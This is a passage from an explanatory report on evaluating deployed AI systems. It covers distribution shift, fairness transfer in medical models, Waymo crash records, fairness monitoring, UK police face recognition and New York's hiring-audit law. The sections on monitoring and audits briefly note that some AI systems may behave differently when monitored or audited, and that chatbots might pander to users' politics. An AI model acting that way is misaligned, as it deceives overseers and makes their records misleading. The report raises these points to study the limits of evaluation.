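In August 2025 the researchers published an expanded version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, with eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 training methods. Changes in the relation were still the most common kind. Methods that train a model for the worst case within a set of populations did no better than ordinary training. The type of model and its settings mattered more than the size or shape of that set. These results suggest that the populations in such sets often don't resemble real changes, but they don't invalidate worst-case fairness audits, because the experiments concerned training.

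Another possible remedy is to add the missing information. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) covers 7,650 combinations of task, old state and new state. It uses a language model to represent each census record, so a developer can include facts about the new state that the record lacks.

### Accuracy on a straight line

When a developer compares several image models, the one that is most accurate on familiar data is often also the most accurate on data from elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types and tested them on both familiar and new data. When they plotted accuracy on the new data against accuracy on the familiar data, the models usually fell close to a straight line.

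The line is clearest on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. If the line lies one unit below the line of equal accuracy, a model with 98% accuracy on the original data gets 84% on the new data, and one with 84% on the original data gets 50%.

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on new data that the line accounts for. It was 0.996 for a re-created version of a standard image test and 0.984 for satellite photos taken in later years. But the line fit poorly for slides of breast tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from 95% down to about 50%, no better than chance, on slides from the new hospital. The hospitals stained and scanned their slides differently.

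This failure resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found, where models with equal test scores behaved differently on new data. It can occur even when the line fits well. If the models in a plot range from poor to excellent, R² can be high even though models with almost the same home accuracy differ in ways that matter to a buyer.

Liu and colleagues found that the line often fails for tabular data (records arranged in rows and columns). They created the change in the last row of the table by altering the age mix of a sample of Californians.

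| Change and task | Drop in accuracy | Share of drop from changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico, income | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii, staying at the same address | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York to Bogotá, taxi trips | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana, public health insurance | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| California to Oregon, traffic accidents | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
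| 2010 to 2017, public health insurance | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Mostly younger to mostly older people, income | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits best in the last two rows, where the change in inputs dominates. The other five rows follow this pattern less closely, since the taxi data has the largest share from a changed relation but also the best fit of the five. Seven examples are too few for a general rule. Even where the line holds, a developer needs outcomes from the new place to find out how far below equality it lies.

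### Fairness fixes that failed elsewhere

Fairness depends on differences between groups, and these can change sharply even if overall accuracy doesn't. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model on 12,024 skin cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states and measured how often its top three suggestions included the correct condition. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 1 percentage point on new US cases and nearly 13 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

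To find the cause, the researchers drew a diagram in which age and sex affect which skin condition a person has, and all three affect the photographs. For each variable, they reweighted the data so that its causes had the same distribution in both countries, and tested whether the variable still differed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Among patients of the same age and sex, some conditions were more common in one country than in the other. The photographs also differed between the countries for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For one condition in older women, for example, the median case had three photos in the US data and five in the Colombian data. Equalized odds is guaranteed to still hold when only prevalence changes, but here the patients' ages and the photographs differed too.

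In a second experiment, they trained a model on patients in a Boston hospital's general intensive care units to predict who would stay more than three days, then tested it in the same hospital's cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, so an audit that reported only the size of the gap would have found no change. But patients aged 45 to 64 were worse off than other age groups in the general units and better off in the cardiac units.

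The researchers then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, it rose to 11.4 points, and the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16. This was one adjustment to one model, but it shows that a change that improves fairness in one setting can worsen it in another.

### Chest X-rays from six collections

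Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested on a much larger scale whether models that are fair where they were trained stay fair elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using different combinations of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods and various settings. They then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

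Their fairness measure was the gap between patient groups in underdiagnosis, which is how often the model calls a sick patient healthy or misses a disease. In Boston, ordinary training produced large gaps. For an enlarged heart, for example, the share of cases missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those 80 or over. Some training methods closed this gap with little loss of AUROC.

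Models' overall AUROC in Boston predicted their AUROC elsewhere well for every task and grouping, but their fairness in Boston did not consistently predict their fairness elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

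An identity in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of the study, helps explain the difference between accuracy and fairness:

new gap = old gap + change in error for group 1 − change in error for group 2.

If a fairness method has already brought the gap between two groups close to zero at the original site, the gap after a move depends almost entirely on how differently the move affects each group. A model trained at Stanford to recognize healthy X-rays had almost no gap between women and men there. In Boston, the share of sick patients it called healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points.

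The identity shows which group the change harmed, but not why. The model may not be the only cause, because the researchers also chose a separate decision threshold for each dataset. They picked the one that maximized a score called F1, which depends on prevalence. Healthy X-rays made up 10% of the Stanford collection and 40% of the Boston one, so some of the increase in errors may come from a more lenient threshold in Boston.

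The earlier version also compares ways to choose a model using only data from home. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping, choosing the model whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' age, race or sex led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at home. The reported p-value for this comparison is about 10⁻⁹³, which is smaller than the test can produce from 42 results per strategy. The calculation probably treated repeated resamples of the same results as new evidence. The strategy is promising, but the statistical support for it is weaker than the p-value implies, and the strategy would be a poor choice where sex or age directly affects the disease.

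Overall accuracy in medical imaging does not always transfer well either. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of cases without the condition that they correctly mark negative) on outside data. Most still caught more than 85% of cases with the condition. A hospital that adopted such a model might miss few patients but get many more false alarms than it had planned for.

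### The first Epic sepsis model

Tests of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model come closer to testing one unchanged model in many places, because Epic introduced local fine-tuning with version 2. Epic developed version 1 with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

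The AUROC was well below Epic's figure, partly because the two evaluations used different definitions of sepsis. At an alert score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Its true positive rate was 33% and its false positive rate was 17%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics, so staff had little to gain from most of its correct alerts.

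Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That would reduce alerts, but the model would then catch fewer than a third of the cases. Changing the threshold also can't improve the AUROC, because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

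The model also performed poorly at some sites outside Michigan. Tuttle and colleagues cite external tests of version 1 with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. These may be the hospitals that most need it. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

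In the later study of version 2, Wong and colleagues compared both versions on the same patients, and version 2 did better at all four health systems. That comparison is more convincing than one between separate studies with different definitions. But they left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because version 2's scores are unreliable then. This excluded 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, so the reported accuracy covers a different share of sepsis patients at each site.

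The alerts may also have influenced the outcomes used to judge them. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders for a borderline patient could then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after hospitals switched to version 2, which makes a large effect less likely. They also recalculated the AUROC using only scores from before clinicians first appeared to suspect sepsis, and it fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

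### How much a few sites can show

These studies use real changes and real outcomes, which no injected fault or worst-case calculation can fully reproduce. Their main weakness is the number of sites. If researchers pick n hospitals at random and then one more, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the highest or lowest result. The chance that the new hospital falls outside the range of the others is therefore

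2 / (n + 1).

With four hospitals, this is 40%. Reducing it to 5% would take 39 hospitals, however many patients each one has. The 227,091 encounters in the study of version 2 make the estimate for each health system precise, but they do little to narrow the prediction for a fifth system.

Evidence for a fairness claim can come from even fewer sites. Only two of the six X-ray collections, those from Boston and Stanford, record patients' race, so the findings on how racial gaps transfer from Boston come from Stanford alone.

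Researchers also rarely choose sites at random. They use hospitals that have suitable records and are willing to share them, and these hospitals may run AI systems more carefully than others. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* covers a more varied group of eight academic, community, urban and rural hospitals, but all are in the Midwest. The make-up of public datasets also depends on how someone assembled them. Two of the X-ray collections come from Bethesda, Maryland, yet a collapsed lung appears in 5% of the images in one and 28% in the other. A model's results on these two collections could differ greatly without showing how hospitals differ.

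The same design could test a language model in several clinics, but the evaluator would have to keep the prompt, settings and connected software the same, as well as the model version. If each clinic wrote its own prompt, the evaluator couldn't tell whether differences in the results came from the patients or the prompts.

Comparisons over time can't use random sampling the way comparisons across sites can, because all the available years are in the past. The census results from 2014 to 2018 are good evidence about those years, but they can't be used to calculate the probability that the same stability will continue.

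## Records of systems in use

An operator can keep recording results after a system goes into service. These records come from the deployment population and can capture changes that past data could not include. Self-driving cars have some of the fullest records, because US companies must report crashes and one also publishes how far its cars drive.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe

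Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was about 0.0000000109. The 3/n rule, with miles in place of cases, gives the distance the cars would have to cover without a death:

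n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

The requirement of 275 million miles is a minimum because it applies only if nobody dies. By the exact binomial bound, one death would raise it to 435 million miles and two deaths to 578 million. Even a car with half the human death rate would be likely to fail the test, with only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

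Small improvements take much longer to demonstrate. If self-driving cars' death rate were 20% below the human rate, an evaluator would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that they were any safer than human drivers. The human rate also changes. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and had since fallen. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving alone before putting them on the road.

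Their calculation leaves out everything else that engineers know about a car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, describes later work by its author and colleagues on how much a driving record adds to existing confidence in a car's safety. Suppose a car's death rate is either the same as the human rate or a tenth of it, and the car then drives 100 million miles without a death. Someone who was 90% sure before the drive that it was the safer kind should now be 96% sure, but someone who was 50% sure should be only 73% sure. Confidence after the drive still depends heavily on earlier evidence, such as simulations and engineering reviews.

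### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs taxis with no human driver. It reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways.

Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The last figure is based on about three crashes, where 58 would be expected at the human rate. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, so the difference is clear despite the small count.

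The table shows crashes with any reported injury, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
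| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes, which make up about half of Waymo's total. These figures don't separate crashes in which the Waymo was hit from behind, which a careful driver can do little to prevent, from those in which it hit the vehicle ahead. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, the differences in head-on and secondary crashes were not statistically significant.

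Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would barely count as evidence of a lower rate. Waymo includes deaths in its other categories but doesn't yet compare them separately. The company also reconstructed past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Although neither the simulations nor the drop in serious injuries measures the death rate, together they make a lower one likely.

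Waymo's analysis is more credible because outsiders can download the data and because an independent study reached a similar conclusion. The study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate overall and 81% lower for injuries.

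The results varied by city, with reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4% above the human rate. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure covers a longer period and includes only crashes with injuries.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily, because the rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. A company with poor results would have less reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's record can't support a claim about self-driving cars in general.

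### What the comparison must adjust for

US regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

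Until 2025, federal rules required companies to log even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. IIHS removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes were serious enough for a typical driver to report. These judgments are somewhat subjective, unlike a count of deployed airbags.

Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes can nearly double the rate, because a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair comparison for its rate is the 3.3 figure.

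Crash rates need to be adjusted for location, with the same kind of reweighting that evaluators use for covariate shift. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same mix would have a rate of 4.8. A fleet that crashed 3 times per million miles would have a slightly higher rate than the city's human drivers overall, but a rate 38% lower than humans driving in the same places. Waymo makes this adjustment by comparing crash rates within small areas of each city.

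Crash rates are higher late at night, but the comparison can't adjust for time of day because the data on human driving gives only annual averages. Weather is less of a problem for the comparison, since both sets of drivers were in the same cities. But none of these cities gets much snow, so the record doesn't show how the cars would perform in it.

The results also depend on which human drivers the robotaxis are compared with. Waymo's comparison group includes drunk drivers and people driving old cars without modern safety features. This is the right group for estimating how robotaxis change the number of crashes today, but a sober person deciding whether to take one might want a stricter comparison. Nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober drivers cover, which makes it hard to compare robotaxis with them alone. A study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re did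 compare robotaxis with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, injury claims were 90% lower than for those newer cars and 92% lower than for all cars, so the age of human drivers' cars explains little of the gap.

### New software, new roads

Waymo's 271 million miles combine data from all its software and hardware versions, because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group. If a new version made one rare situation more dangerous, years of good results from earlier versions would hide the problem.

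After each release, an evaluator can quickly rebuild the record on ordinary injuries, but not on the worst outcomes. Waymo's cars now drive millions of miles a week, so a new version could reach 10 million miles within weeks. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their past rate, about 7, which is enough to tell the two rates apart. But human drivers would have only about two serious crashes, and a version no better than a human driver would have a 12% chance of having none.

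A software fix can also fail without showing up in crash records. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing in Atlanta and Austin. In November 2026 the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for completing the software update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

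The main comparison leaves out freeways, which are a new environment. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's taxis from its freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that, according to state officials, three taxis had driven into closed construction zones in separate incidents and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. The good record on city streets was still accurate, but it did not predict these failures.

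A new city is a milder change. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varied only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five cities, while the rate for human drivers varied from 1.95 to 6.71. This consistency is encouraging, but even if Waymo had chosen its cities at random, the rate in a sixth city would have a one in three chance of falling outside the range of the first five.

### Detecting a change in time

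An operator who waits for an annual report may find out about a change long after it began. Continuous monitoring looks for changes as they happen, and a lender could do it in these steps:

1. Keep a reference sample of applications, scores and outcomes from the period covered by the last full evaluation.
2. Compare new applications with the sample each week. A change in incomes or ages shows up immediately, but it might not affect accuracy.
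3. Track the share of applicants accepted in each group. This also needs no outcomes, but a change can have several explanations, as the jump in sepsis alerts during the pandemic did.
4. When loans come due, compare the predictions with what happened. Only this step measures accuracy directly.
5. If an alarm goes off, investigate the cause before retraining the model, because the fault may lie in a data feed.

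Repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on fresh data every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests avoid this problem by accumulating evidence in a way that allows constant checking.

A lender whose borrowers have defaulted 5% of the time can use a running score to detect a rise to 10%. The score starts at 1. The lender multiplies it by 0.10/0.05, or 2, after each default and by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, after each repayment. If the default rate is still 5%, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the lender keeps checking. If the rate is 10%, the score reaches 20 after about 150 loans on average.

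This version reacts slowly to a change that comes late. After 1,000 loans at the old default rate, the score would typically be below one ten-millionth, and a rise to 10% would then take nearly 1,000 more loans to detect. A method called CUSUM fixes this by never letting the score fall below 1, so a good history can't delay the alarm. But CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes. The lender sets the alarm level, and a higher level makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

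Outcomes are also delayed. If the lender makes 50 loans a month and needs a year to see whether each is repaid, it takes about 15 months to collect 150 results for loans made after the change. By then the lender has made about 750 loans under the new conditions. Monitoring can limit the damage from a change, but it can detect lower accuracy only after the system has misjudged some people.

### Fairness monitors and missing outcomes

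Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors that track fairness from a stream of decisions without access to the model. After each decision, the monitor updates its estimate of a fairness measure, such as the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, and the interval around that estimate. In their tests, each update took less than a millisecond.

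The monitors offer two kinds of guarantee. A pointwise interval has, for example, a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one chosen moment, while a uniform interval has a 95% chance of containing it at all moments simultaneously. A regulator who checks a bank daily and acts the first time a pointwise interval excludes equal treatment would have much more than a 5% chance of accusing a fair bank. Uniform intervals keep that chance to at most 5%, but they are wider, so real unfairness takes longer to establish.

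Both guarantees assume the decisions follow a Markov chain, in which the chance of each event depends only on the current state, such as an applicant's group and credit score. The probabilities are unknown but must stay fixed. If the monitor has data on every state, it can estimate them from counts. If credit scores are hidden, the process must also have settled into a stable long-run pattern, and the monitor needs a bound on how quickly the effects of the starting point fade.

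The fixed probabilities seriously limit the method's ability to detect drift. If a bank treated two groups equally for its first 9,000 decisions and then began to favor one, the estimate would mostly reflect the earlier period for a long time. Henzinger and colleagues have a separate method for populations that change in response to decisions, but it gives only pointwise guarantees. Software for this kind of monitoring is also at an early stage. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool specifically for fairness in *FairMon* because they found critical shortcomings in using existing monitoring tools for this purpose.

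No monitor can count outcomes that never happen, such as repayments by applicants the bank refused. These invented figures show how little the bank's records may reveal about equalized odds:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 700 | 400 |
| Accepted and repaid | 630 | 360 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 300 | 600 |
| Possible true positive rate | 68% to 100% | 38% to 100% |

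The positive predictive value is 90% in both groups, so the bank satisfies predictive parity. Its true positive rate in each group depends on how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. In group B, the rate is 38% (360/960) if all 600 refused applicants would have repaid, and 100% if none would have. Group B's rate could therefore be as much as 62 percentage points below group A's or 32 points above it, and collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

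The bank could learn more by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it accepted 60 of the 600 refused applicants in group B and 30 repaid, it would estimate that 300 of the 600 would have repaid, which gives a true positive rate of about 55%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 62%. The bank would lose money on 30 loans, and 30 people would have debts they can't repay. A hospital could not ethically run the same kind of test by withholding treatment from patients who seem to have sepsis.

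### Face recognition in British policing

Fairness can also depend on a setting that the operator changes after testing, such as the threshold for suggesting a match. Police in the UK use face recognition software to search the Police National Database for photographs of people who look like a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tested how often the software suggested a match for someone who was not in the photographs searched. At one of the lower thresholds, this happened in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

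The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police leaders had known of the bias since September 2024. They had ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

A laboratory result at the higher threshold would therefore have been accurate but would not have described the system in use. The police records don't show how many of the matches lost in the drop from 56% to 14% were correct, since investigators often don't know whether the person they are looking for is in the database. Officers also review the suggestions, so a false match may not lead to a false arrest. Measuring how often it does, and for whom, would require following cases to their end.

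### What practitioners say is missing

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the problems that people run into when they monitor AI systems. The report, also known as NIST AI 800-4, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its authors held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees from government, companies, universities and nonprofits, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

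| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operations | Is the service consistently available across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Are people getting clear, high-quality results? |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? |

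Fairness has no category of its own. It comes up mainly in an attendee's question, listed under large-scale impacts, about how to tell whether some groups suffer more harm than others.

Many of the gaps concern functionality. Attendees lacked agreed baselines, thresholds for taking action, and reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. They also found it hard to tell when a model had gone out of date. Missing outcomes are an even bigger problem for a language model that drafts letters or gives advice than for a lender, because there may be no single correct answer to wait for.

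User feedback is a poor substitute, since attendees expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. More detailed logs would help, but they can expose private conversations. Companies also have little incentive to disclose failures that could embarrass them. Some AI systems may behave differently when they detect monitoring, which would make the records misleading.

Rao and colleagues used discussion notes and excerpts from papers published before July 2025, and did not measure how common these problems are. The larger number of comments on human factors may partly reflect who attended the discussions. The list is still useful because people with different roles described similar obstacles.

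Most AI systems are far from having a record like Waymo's. Each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, and attendees said that current tracking depends heavily on news coverage. A crash that deploys an airbag is easy to define, and Waymo publishes the miles driven. An evaluator of a chatbot usually doesn't know how many harmful answers it gave or how many conversations it had, so 50 reported incidents could mean a high rate of harm or a very low one.

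## Outside audits and cryptographic proofs

Most records of how an AI system performs belong to the company that built it or the company that runs it, and both have reasons to publish good results and withhold the rest. In an outside audit, someone independent of both examines the system. What the audit can establish depends on what the auditor is allowed to see and whether the audited system is the one people encounter.

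### What an auditor can examine

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Test sets, hand-made attempts to cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each output | Better-targeted attempts to cause failures |
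| White-box | Weights and internal activations, with permission to retrain | Efficient searches for failures, study of the model's internal workings |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, the developer's own test results | Tracing a problem to its source |

Matched-pair tests, repeated runs and most of the other experiments on language models described above require only queries. Queries can prove that a failure exists by producing one, but they can't rule out failures, because there are far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Casper and colleagues conclude that no finite number of queries supports a guarantee without further assumptions.

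The binomial bound relies on one such assumption, that the audited requests are a random sample of real use. Even if they are, an auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 requests can't rule out nearly 10,000 failures a day in a service that answers ten million requests daily. If one rare phrase causes all the failures, the sample may well not include it.

An auditor who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect answers and look for pandering, but one with access to the model's activations can train a classifier on them to detect whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier can't tell,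 the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, which is stronger evidence against pandering than a collection of harmless answers. An auditor who can retrain the model can also check whether retraining on a few examples restores harmful abilities that safety training had suppressed.

Documents and data help an auditor understand why a problem occurs and decide where else to look. An auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group labeled the training data knows which biases to test for. A list of the developer's tests shows the auditor what the developer hasn't tested.

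*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favorable view of queries, arguing that query access is the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with wanting more access when the stakes are high. The paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, but that holds only if the auditor reaches the same system as users do and the system doesn't treat the auditor differently.

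The main objection to deeper access is that auditors might leak trade secrets, or weights that other people could misuse. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work on site in a secure room, as nuclear inspectors do, or through an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the weights. Contracts and legal penalties already bind financial auditors to secrecy. The researchers add that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. These points answer the objection well for on-site work, but an interface is harder to secure because some of its outputs could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. The researchers call designing a flexible and secure interface an open problem.

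Even auditors with full access to a system can miss flaws. Methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect, and cryptographers have proved that some kinds of model can contain behavior that no practical inspection would find. Developers who know the tests in advance can also game an audit by making their system do well on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

### New York City's hiring audits

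The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was one of the first US laws to require bias audits of hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), the rules took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor complete an audit within the year before the tool's use, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates about the tool.

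The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Its main measure is

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and a tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

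Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. A 2024 study by Wright and colleagues found 13 of each, according to Gerchick and colleagues. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because employers have wide latitude to decide that their software isn't a covered tool. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching between July 2023 and November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although not all such software falls under the law. Employers must renew an audit every year if they keep using the tool, but the team could find only 13 follow-up reports from 2024 for the 25 reports from 2023.

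In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized DCWP's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 potential violations at 32 companies where DCWP had found only one.

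DCWP had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This is a basic weakness in the law's design, since an employer that stays silent is much harder to catch than one that publishes a flawed audit. DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts these audits.

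### What the impact ratio misses

The impact ratio measures demographic parity, so a tool that chose people at random would score close to 1. A tool that selected equal shares of men and women but rejected qualified women much more often than qualified men would also score close to 1.

The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide what happens at any one of them. In this invented example, ten employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants:

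| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine employers | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| The tenth employer | 500 of 1,000 | 250 of 1,000 | 0.50 |
| All ten combined | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,750 of 10,000 | 0.95 |

All ten employers could post the ratio of 0.95, including the one that selects women at half the rate of men. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from different employers, and think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably posted results from the same analyses of the vendor HireVue's tools. The law allows this, but applicants often can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer they are applying to.

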